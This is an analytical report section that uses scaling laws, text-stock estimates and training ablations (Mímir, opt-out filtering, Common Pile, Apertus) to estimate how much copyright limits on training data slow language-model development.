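Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they varied the model's size within a fixed compute budget and found that each budget had a best size. A model that is too large gets through too little text before the compute runs out, while one that is too small cannot learn enough from the text. As the budget grew, the best model size and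 number of tokens grew in roughly equal proportion, so a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan's training schedule, which was the same length for every run and made training on less data look worse than it needed to.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that as compute grows, model size and training data should increase in equal proportion. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, which was four times larger but trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Developers who wanted to use more compute efficiently therefore needed more text, and copyright could limit how much they can get.

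### The formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.88 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a lower limit on the loss for any model, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using too small a model, which shrinks as N grows, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little text, which shrinks as D grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from the training runs, and a and b determine how quickly the two terms shrink.

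Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their scaling formula in 2022 were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, which is roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849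 to 0.28 increased the error.

The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658) restore the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later re-tested the original guidance and also found it robust.

### A run on 15 trillion tokens

For a run on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, the data term is 2,085.43 / (15 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.0316. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when *a* times the size term equals *b* times the data term, because shifting a little compute between model size and data then wouldn't lower it. The size term should therefore be 0.0332, which requires a model with 0.92 trillion parameters. The run uses 6 × 0.92 trillion × 15 trillion operations, or about 8.3 × 10^25, and its final loss is 1.8172 + 0.0332 + 0.0316 = 1.8820.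 Only the last two terms, which total 0.0648, can be reduced.

When a developer keeps model size and data in balance, this reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, where 0.178 is ab / (a + b). Ten times the compute therefore cuts it by about a third. This relationship allows any change in data to be expressed as an equivalent change in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, extra data equivalent to multiplying compute by *g* saves ln(*g*) / ln(5) years.

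If a developer loses 8% of its tokens, roughly the share that researchers have measured a developer losing by respecting opt-outs, it can use the same compute to train a slightly larger model, with 1.0 trillion parameters instead of 0.92 trillion. The data term rises from 0.0316 to 0.0326 and the size term falls from 0.0332 to 0.0323, so the two changes almost cancel. The model performs as well as one from a balanced run with 0.25% less compute, which puts the developer about half a day behind.

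Losing half the data has a much larger effect, though still a small one. The data term rises to 0.0407, and the size term falls to 0.0261 because the model is twice as large. A balanced run would reach the same total, 0.0668, with 16% less compute.

| Case, all with the same compute | Tokens | Parameters | Loss above the floor | Compute-equivalent | Time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal run | 15T | 0.92T | 0.0648 | baseline | baseline |
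| Loses 8% of its data | 13.8T | 1.0T | 0.0648 | 0.25% less | half a day later |
| Loses half its data | 7.5T | 1.85T | 0.0668 | 16% less | 1.3 months later |
| Gets an offer of twice the data and ignores it | 15T | 0.92T | 0.0648 | no change | no change |
| Gets an offer of twice the data and uses it all | 30T | 0.46T | 0.0668 | 16% less | 1.3 months later |
| Has only a quarter of its optimal data | 3.75T | 3.7T | 0.0729 | 49% less | 5 months later |

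*T = trillion.*

Doubling the available data is the case closest to a copyright reform, and it would not improve a compute-optimal run. To train on all 30 trillion tokens, the developer would have to buy more compute or halve its model, and halving the model does more harm than the extra text does good. Losing a little data also does little harm, because near the optimum the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. The penalty for losing 4% of the data is about a quarter of the penalty for losing 8%.

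A run with only a quarter of its optimal data is data-constrained, meaning that the developer would train on more text but cannot get any that is suitable. If a reform doubled its supply from 3.75 trillion to 7.5 trillion tokens, the run would gain as much as a balanced run gains from 64% more compute, or 3.7 months of compute growth at the current rate. Even that may undervalue the text, because a developer with no other source of data can only use a growing compute budget to make its model larger. Matching the doubled data that way would take 2.8 times the compute, or 7.6 months of growth.

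So the value of looser rules depends mostly on whether frontier runs are data-constrained.

### Reading the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on what it has more than once. The Chinchilla formula cannot handle this, because it treats every token as new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D with a quantity they called effective data:

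effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. If R* were 5, to pick an illustrative value, the first extra pass would count as 0.91 of a pass over new text and four extra passes would count as 2.75. Repetition could never make the text worth more than six times its original size. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that training for several passes is worthwhile but has diminishing returns, and that mixing in computer code could stretch a limited supply of text by about another factor of two.

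Their formula has a weakness that matters if text runs out. In it, extra passes over the same text can become worthless but never harmful. Real models that read the same text too often overfit, which means they start to learn that text instead of general patterns, and their loss on new text rises. Larger models overfit sooner. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is a constant times R × N / U. It grows with the number of extra passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the developer finds more unique text.

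Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed budget. The plain Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the text, the effective-data formula gave 950 million and seven, and the formula with the penalty gave 2.2 billion and three. The model from the formula with the penalty predicted new text best. The researchers also found that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%. Developers can therefore reduce some of the harm from scarce text by changing how they train models, without any new text.

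Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model trained on repeated text, they calculated how much new text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens, and tokens in later passes were worth less. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes in runs with up to about 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

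Because developers can repeat data, losing some of it would delay them less than the table suggests. A developer that loses half its 15 trillion tokens can train on the other half twice instead of doubling the size of its model, which would roughly double the cost of running it. At Chai and Xiong's lowest value for a second pass, the loss causes a delay of about two weeks instead of 1.3 months. A developer with a quarter of its optimal data could train on it four times. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens in four-pass runs were worth between 0.59 and 0.81 of new ones, and at those values the delay is between one and three months instead of five.

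Repeating text helps only up to a point, though. As the compute budget grew, the best run on a fixed supply of unique text used a bigger model and more passes over the text, until the predicted loss stopped falling at five or six passes. Beyond that point, more compute made the model worse, however the developer divided it between model size and passes. The limit was 164 million parameters with 0.5 billion unique tokens and 297 million with a billion. Doubling the text therefore raised the largest useful compute budget nearly fourfold. A developer that had reached this limit would value new text very highly.

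Chai and Xiong's models had at most about two billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the 0.92 trillion in the worked example. There is reason for caution in applying their results to frontier models, because the best number of passes over the same text fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to four for a two-billion-parameter one. When the text grew along with the model, the best number barely changed. Frontier models are growing much faster than the supply of human writing, so the first pattern is probably more relevant to them.

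### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock of public text, meaning all human-written text on the public internet that is good enough to train on, comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study by Epoch AI. They estimated the number of pages in Google's index by searching for 100 words whose frequency they already knew and using the number of results Google reported for each. They got about 250 billion pages, with a wide range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a raw total of about 510 trillion tokens.

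Most of this text is not worth training on. Filtering experiments suggested that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text can be used for training without much harm to the model. Villalobos and colleagues then increased the stock by up to a factor of five to account for training on the same text more than once. They estimate an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

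The 300 trillion figure can be roughly reconstructed by taking a fifth of 510 trillion, which gives about 100 trillion unique tokens of usable text, and multiplying by three to account for repeated training passes. Chai and Xiong's measurements support the multiplier, since five passes in which the average repeat is worth half a new token come to 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. About two-thirds of the 300 trillion therefore comes from repeating the same text, so any new text released by a reform should be compared with the 100 trillion.

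Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when the largest training runs would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Their 2022 forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because it assumed that good training data had to be about half books, papers and other curated text. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, and that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once. Both findings make copyrighted books and journals less important, at least as a source of quantity.

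Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its 2024 estimate. Stanford's 2026 AI Index repeats the range of 2026 to 2032, according to a commentary by Data Stewards.

The date when text runs out also depends on how developers train. Many train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about eleven times the Chinchilla ratio. If frontier developers used five times the ratio, they would exhaust the stock around 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, they would have exhausted it in 2025. Legal limits on text could therefore start to matter for these developers years before they affected a compute-optimal run.

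Using up the stock of text would not stop progress at once. A developer could keep enlarging its model while the amount of text stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues expect this to bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in balanced compute, spread over three to six years, before a plateau. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a similar answer. As the model grows without limit, the size term in the loss approaches zero, leaving only the data term, which is about half the original loss above the floor. A balanced run would need 56 times the compute to reach the same loss. But this calculation has no penalty for overfitting. If the results of Lovelace and of Chai and Xiong hold for much larger models, a developer that also relies on heavy repetition would reach its limit sooner, and new text would be worth more.

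### Whether frontier runs are data-constrained

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. If all that compute had gone into pretraining, the corrected formula would give a model of 2.3 trillion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, well within the 100 trillion unique tokens on the usable web. A run ten times larger would need about 110 trillion tokens, which is about the whole usable web used once, or a third of it used five times.

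By this estimate, the largest runs are probably not data-constrained in general text yet, but they are getting close. They would need far more compute to be in the position of the run with a quarter of its optimal data. A developer with an entire effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would be in that position if its compute-optimal run required 1,200 trillion, and such a run would take more than a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching that level would take about four and a half years, or about three years using the low estimate of the stock, 100 trillion tokens.

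A serious objection to this is that developers do not have the whole indexed web. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens, and a fifth of that is only 26 trillion. A smaller developer that relies on it, or a frontier developer that filters very strictly, might already be short of data. Lovelace and colleagues say flatly that high-quality data, not compute, is now the bottleneck, and point out that developers keep discarding most of the web and training repeatedly on small, carefully chosen collections.

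The shortage is also worse in some areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists text in languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as especially scarce. A developer could have plenty of text overall and still have too little in Hungarian or cardiology. Looser copyright rules would be more likely to improve a model in those areas than to improve its general ability.

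### How much looser rules could add

A rough estimate of the extra text requires the number of works and their average length. The length is easier to estimate. In the samples that Villalobos and colleagues measured, the average book in Books3 had 587,352 characters, or about 141,500 tokens at 4.15 characters per token. The average paper on arXiv, a free archive of scientific papers, had about 15,500 tokens.

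Nobody knows exactly how many books and journal articles exist. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010, which at 141,500 tokens each comes to 18.4 trillion tokens. A reform would release far less than that, since many of those books exist only on paper, some are long out of copyright, and others are near-duplicate editions. A generous guess is that a developer could buy or scan 10 million more books within a few years, which would add 1.4 trillion tokens. An assumed 100 million journal articles, at 15,500 tokens each, would contain 1.6 trillion.

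Opted-out sites are probably the largest source. If 8% of the 250 billion pages in Google's index were off limits, those 20 billion pages would hold 35 trillion raw tokens at 1,750 tokens a page. If a fifth survived filtering, 7 trillion would be usable. Opted-out sites tend to carry edited text, so the proportion that survives may well be higher.

| Source | Assumed number | Tokens each | Usable total |
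|---|---|---|---|
| Books a developer could buy or scan | 10 million | 141,500 | 1.4 trillion |
| Every book in Google's 2010 count | 130 million | 141,500 | 18.4 trillion |
| Journal articles | 100 million | 15,500 | 1.6 trillion |
| Opted-out web pages | 20 billion | 1,750, of which a fifth is usable | 7 trillion |

The total is about 10 trillion tokens with ten million books and 27 trillion with every book, or 10% and 27% of the 100 trillion unique tokens already on the web. Both totals overstate what developers lack today, because Villalobos and colleagues already counted the opted-out pages in their stock, and developers already hold older copies of many of those pages, as well as millions of books.

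A compute-optimal run would gain nothing from the extra quantity. For a run with a quarter of its optimal data, 10% more text would be worth three to five weeks, depending on whether the developer could otherwise keep its model and data in balance, and 27% more would be worth seven to thirteen. These figures ignore repetition, which would lower them for most developers. New text becomes more valuable again at the limit Chai and Xiong found, where more compute no longer helps at all. If the largest useful compute budget grows almost fourfold with each doubling of unique text, 10% more text would raise it by about 20%, or six weeks of growth, and 27% more would be worth about three and a half months.

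Even if training text is severely scarce, the extra text brings frontier models forward by only weeks or a few months. New writing on opted-out sites would add little speed after that, because Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by no more than 10% a year, while demand for training text has been growing about 2.4-fold a year.

### How far to trust these numbers

Hoffmann's largest models had 16 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The worked example has a model nearly 60 times larger, with 30 times the data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer alternative on several sets of training runs. On four of them, the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times larger far outside the range of the fitted data than within it. Halving the data in the worked example also raised the loss by only 0.002, while Besiroglu and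 colleagues could read a loss from the chart only to within about 0.01, and their estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03. The half-day and 1.3-month estimates come from the shape of the fitted curve, and no experiment has measured such small differences in loss at this scale.

The optimal number of tokens per parameter is the weakest part of these calculations. Besiroglu and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 for runs of 10^26 operations or more. With the faulty 2022 constants, the optimum for the same compute budget would be about 36 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The run on 15 trillion would then be data-constrained, and doubling its data would be worth about 1.6 months instead of nothing. If the true optimum is nearer to 40 tokens per parameter than to 16, frontier developers are closer to running short of text than these calculations suggest.

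The conversion to months depends on how fast training compute grows, which could change. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer stops being worthwhile. If compute growth slowed from five times a year to three, every delay and gain in months would be nearly 50% longer. Better training methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and counting them as well would shorten every figure by more than a third.

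All of this also treats loss as a stand-in for what a model can do, which is a disputed yardstick.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that all text is of equal quality. More text doesn't help a compute-optimal run, because each extra token takes compute to process, but a developer can replace worse text with better text and process the same number of tokens. Near the optimum, data that improves a model as much as 10% more tokens would, without using extra compute, has about the same effect as 10% more compute. Ten million new books would make up 9% of a run on 15 trillion tokens. Replacing web pages with those books would bring the model forward by about three weeks if a book token were as useful for training as two web tokens, and by 2.3 months if it were as useful as five, even for a developer that already had all the text it could use.

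## Training models with and without protected text

Scaling formulas measure data in tokens, so they cannot show whether a page of a published book improves a model more than a page of the web. Researchers can test this with ablations, like the one Meta ran on pirated books. Each ablation compares two full training runs, one with the text and one without it, and nearly all the public ones come from libraries, universities and nonprofits working with small models.

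A Norwegian team withheld published books and newspapers from training, and a Swiss team withheld websites that had opted out. Looser rules would add roughly those texts to the training data. A team led from Toronto went much further and kept only openly licensed text, which is closer to what developers would have left if they needed permission for everything.

### Books and newspapers in Norway

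In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders' organisations demanded compensation for the use of their works in AI training. The government wanted evidence first and told the National Library to collect it. The library formed a consortium with two universities in January 2024 and had until 1 July to finish, according to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024). Few institutions could have run the experiment, but the library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers through legal deposit, and the rights holders agreed to the research.

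In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) built two collections of text. The base corpus has 40 billion words from web crawls, Wikipedia, code, government reports and out-of-copyright books. The extended corpus adds protected books and newspapers, for a total of 82 billion words. Because the base corpus still includes copyrighted web pages, the experiment measures what publishers' archives add to an ordinary web collection, which is also what matters for a reform.

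The team trained four main models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 256 billion tokens apiece. Two started from random parameters, one on each corpus. The other two started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The researchers then continued training the model they had trained from scratch on the base corpus, separately on each of nine subsets of the protected material, such as only newspapers or only fiction. They also trained the four main models further on about 5,000 written instructions, for a total of 17 models.

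They scored every model on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped into nine skills such as translation, summarisation and world knowledge. A model's total score is the sum of its nine skill scores, each out of 100.

| Training text, all from scratch | Words added to the base | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | none | 413.98 | baseline |
| Extended corpus | 42.0 billion | 441.83 | +6.73% |
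| Base, then nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | 440.97 | +6.52% |
| Base, then newspapers | 9.0 billion | 440.35 | +6.37% |
| Base, then all books and newspapers | 26.1 billion | 435.64 | +5.23% |
| Base, then all books | 18.1 billion | 427.30 | +3.22% |
| Base, then translated books | 4.7 billion | 409.54 | −1.07% |
| Base, then fiction | 5.3 billion | 408.20 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain with a fifth of the extra words. Adding every book as well made the result slightly worse.

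The loss from fiction contradicts Meta's internal test, in which novels helped a Llama model answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. The design of the Norwegian study may partly explain its result. The researchers gave every slice the same amount of training, so the model read the fiction more than five times but the newspapers only about twice, and it finished its training on only novels. The tasks may also have been a poor fit for novels. The fiction model wrote the most varied text but did worst on grammar and punctuation, which the team called the "Jon Fosse paradox" after the Norwegian Nobel laureate who wrote *Septology* without full stops. The National Library concedes that it had no good way to score creative writing and that its tests may favour commercially useful tasks.

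Some of the headline gain of 6.73% may also come from text other than the protected books and newspapers. The larger corpus had 42 billion more words than the base corpus, and the protected books and newspapers account for only 26 billion of them. The other 16 billion seem to be mostly web text in English and other Scandinavian languages, which the team added to keep the proportions between languages constant.

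Both models processed the same number of tokens, so the base model had to reread its corpus more often. De la Rosa and colleagues estimate that it made about three passes through its corpus and the other model made two, though the library's word counts suggest closer to four for the base model. Based on Chai and Xiong's measurements of repeated tokens, a four-pass run is worth 14% to 31% less than the same number of tokens of new text. The base model therefore had a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of books or newspapers.

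The models trained on single slices each had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with, about 16% more training. The team did not train the base model for another 10,000 steps on its original corpus, so it is unclear how much of the 6.37% gain from newspapers came from training longer.

The results for the models that started from Mistral 7B matter more for frontier AI. With the protected text, the model scored 482.98, and without it 480.28, a difference of 0.56%. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The model without the protected text ranked higher on sentiment analysis and world knowledge. Even the original Mistral 7B, with no extra Norwegian training, scored 448.01, more than the model trained from scratch on the whole extended corpus.

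De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral had already trained on so much other text that additional text of any quality brought diminishing returns, or its undisclosed training data already included material similar to the Norwegian archives, which would have contaminated the comparison. Under either explanation, a frontier developer resembles the team that started from Mistral far more than the team that started from scratch. Post-training also shrank the gap. After the instruction stage, the protected text improved the models trained from scratch by 2.9% and those built on Mistral by 0.1%.

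After seeing the results, some newspaper owners who had earlier allowed the library to use their text for language technology asked to reinterpret those agreements, so the team could not release its models as planned. It removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base corpus and trained replacements, which performed about as well.

Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, signed on 19 December 2025, Norway's National Library pays 45 million kroner for 2026 (between $4 million and $5 million) to train Norwegian language models on press articles. Kopinor licenses copying on behalf of 23 associations of authors, publishers, journalists and artists. The agreement does not cover books, magazines or pictures. Copyright owners can exclude their works from future training, and the library can share the finished models but not the training text.

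The agreement avoids the main obstacle in Meta's licensing talks, the number of separate owners. Under Norway's system of extended collective licensing, if the state approves Kopinor as a representative organisation, its licence also covers owners who never joined it. A country can therefore require payment without forcing a developer to negotiate with each author.

The contract cites Mímir as proof that protected material has "substantial value" for training. But it also allows the library to build on models that others have already pretrained, the case where Mímir found that such material had almost no value. The experiment therefore does little to justify the amount, though the payment may still make sense as cultural policy or as the price of a model that the state can share lawfully.

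### Websites that opted out

Most of the text that copyright may keep from developers in Europe is on websites whose owners have refused AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much lower a model scores on tests when its developer respects those refusals. They call this difference the data compliance gap.

Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages taken from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt file blocked at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025. They applied the blocks retroactively, so they removed even pages archived in 2015 if the site had since blocked one of these crawlers. The filter took out 8% of the tokens. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one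 from the filtered version. Because both models processed the same amount of text, the experiment tests the effect of losing particular sites, not the effect of having less data.

Across ten standard tests, the compliant model averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. To simulate a future in which all news publishers refuse, the team also removed 1,158 news sites and another 4% of the tokens. The resulting model averaged 42.6.

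These averages are less informative than they look because the models were too weak for several of the tests. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, and both models got about 20% right, the same as guessing. On OpenBookQA, which offers four answers, they scored 26% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-choice test on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 41.4 to 41.1. The safest reading is that the tests showed no difference and could have detected only a fairly large one.

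Fan and colleagues do have a good explanation for a small gap, which is that the same information survives elsewhere. They found passages of 50 consecutive tokens shared with *New York Times* articles in 0.354% of documents in the full collection and in 0.267% after filtering. Opting out removed only about a quarter of the overlap because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. Similarly, in Jia and Nagaraj's name test, the full text of a book mattered least when other sites had written about it.

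A developer that respects robots.txt still trains on much of what the objecting publishers wrote, through copies elsewhere. If the law made developers trace and delete every copy, the loss could be greater than anything the experiment measured.

Medicine was the exception. The team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with text from nine opted-out medical sites, including WebMD and JAMA Network, mixed back in. It scored 63.0 on PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research, against 61.4 for a model that continued training without those sites. On a set of public health and science claims, it scored 46.9 against 44.5. Restoring ten news sites did not consistently change scores on questions about news, and restoring maths and science sites did not help on a science test.

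The medical gap is plausible, since a few large publishers dominate health information, but it is weaker evidence than its place in the paper's abstract suggests. The nine sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the compliant corpus. Mixed in at their natural proportion, they would have added only about 200 million tokens to the extra training, which is very little text to move a score by two points. The gain on PubMedQA did not appear in a shorter run. Scores in the same experiment also rose and fell by about a point for no evident reason, so chance may account for much of a gain of 1.6 or 2.4 points.

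Removing a newspaper from the training data may also remove knowledge of what it reported. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant one 27.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much larger models did far better without being shown the articles during the test. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly, either because OpenAI had trained on the newspaper or because many other sites covered the same events.

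### Only openly licensed text

Requiring permission for all training would remove far more than 8% of the web. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*, to test how good a model can be without any text that needs permission. Some of it is not under copyright, such as old books, court opinions and US government documents. The rest is openly licensed, including open-access papers, open-source code, Wikipedia and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

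The team spent much of its effort checking licences, because people often repost protected text under an open licence they have no right to grant. It used only sources where it was confident that the owner had set the terms. It also excluded text written by other AI models. Developers now use such text heavily, but its legal status is unclear when the model that wrote it was trained on protected works.

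In the cleanest comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained separate small models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens from each of several text collections. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile scored higher on every test than those trained on earlier openly licensed collections. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered crawl of the ordinary web, it scored lower on most tests but higher on those that resemble school and university exams. It did worst on tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model must predict how an ordinary scene continues. Other researchers have found that HellaSwag scores depend on training text from personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, and the Common Pile has little of these.

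If everyday writing is what openly licensed models lack, licensing deals with large publishers would not solve the problem, because they would not supply that writing.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and token count, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests, and was especially strong at programming. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2. People who argue that developers do not need protected text usually cite this result.

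The comparison with the first two generations of Llama is limited because those models date from 2023, and Comma's developers had two more years of published advice on filtering, mixing and finishing a training run. Better methods may have hidden some of the performance they lost by using openly licensed text. As a marker of current practice, they also included Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, which was well ahead on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues rightly say that comparing models trained on such different numbers of tokens is not a fair test of the data, but a developer limited to openly licensed text could not easily match Qwen3's total.

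The Common Pile, at 8 terabytes or about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, is the largest collection of its kind that its makers know of. The team planned up to six passes over its better sources for a training run on 1 trillion tokens, and the run on 2 trillion went through some of them 16 times. By the scaling formula, a developer with enough compute for 15 trillion tokens but only this collection to train on would be ten or eleven months behind if it never repeated any text, and three to five months behind if it went through everything four times. The real delay could be longer, because filtering would shrink the collection and the formula treats a patent as equal to a good web page. But a large company could collect more openly licensed text than an academic team did, which would shorten the delay.

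For images, openly licensed material is scarcer still. LAION-5B is a public index of 5.85 billion captioned pictures on the web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers who studied its licences found that fewer than 0.01% of the pictures, or under 600,000, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Most of the rest carry no clear statement. More openly licensed images can be found elsewhere. CommonCanvas, a project Kandpal and colleagues mention, found about 70 million under Creative Commons licences. The LAION count measures how much of the index a permission rule would put at risk, but it doesn't measure how much worse an image generator would be, because nobody trained a model to get it.

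### A large model that respects opt-outs

Apertus is the largest attempt to build a general model under strict rules about data. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, about 40% of it non-English. They applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older crawls, as Fan and colleagues had done at the same institutions. They also changed the training objective so the model would rarely repeat passages word for word.

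Apertus was less strict than the Common Pile about excluding protected text. Much of its text comes from web crawls, and Kandpal and colleagues note that an open licence on a crawl does not cover the individual pages in it. Apertus therefore trained on the work of many owners who had never objected, which is roughly what European law allows.

Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, so respecting opt-outs did not leave it short of text overall. But Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was still about two years behind the best American models when it came out, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*.

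The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a further 4 trillion tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on a further 2 trillion, under the same opt-out rules. They also added image and audio understanding and an optional reasoning mode. The new models beat the old ones on nearly every test. The smaller model follows instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including some whose developers disclose little about their data. But Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail models with public weights and undisclosed data. According to Swissinfo, the larger model remains well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

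A practical test gave similar results. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, compared Apertus with OpenAI's models in its chatbot that answers questions about the city. On one measure of how well the answers matched, the Apertus system improved from 40% to 59% with version 1.5, while the system using OpenAI's models improved from 70% to 87%.

No one can tell how much of these gaps comes from respecting copyright, because nobody trained a second Apertus without the restrictions. A Swiss public project also differs from a company like Alibaba in other ways, including staff, compute and post-training. Some people who work with Apertus do attribute part of the gaps to the restrictions. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that being unable to use some data affects performance. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy called the resulting quality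 gap slight.

Copyright does not appear to be the main cause of Apertus's weaknesses. The model does well at translation and conversation, where protected prose might be expected to help, and badly at mathematics and programming. Opt-outs do remove some technical sites, including Stack Exchange, a large group of question-and-answer forums for programmers and scientists, which Fan and colleagues had to filter out. But its users' posts carry an open licence, and Kandpal and colleagues collected them lawfully from an archive.

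Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" in the announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Apertus is therefore a poor gauge of how fast a frontier developer could move under the same rules.

### From small models to the frontier

The controlled experiments are much smaller than current frontier training runs. The table compares a rough estimate of the compute used in each (6 operations × parameters × tokens) with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4.

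| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used more by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, from scratch | 1.5 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^20 | 560,000 |
| Mímir | 7 billion | 256 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 46,000 |
| Comma, larger run | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 6,000 |
| Apertus 1.0, without a matched twin | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 80 |

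Training larger models could increase or decrease the effect of protected text. Fan and colleagues worry that their models were too small to absorb much detail, and larger models do memorise more of their training data. A frontier model might retain details from a medical textbook that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would forget, so the gap could widen. But a larger training run also includes far more substitutes for any given text, which could narrow the gap. In Mímir, prior training on other text reduced the value of a national library from 6.73% to 0.56%.

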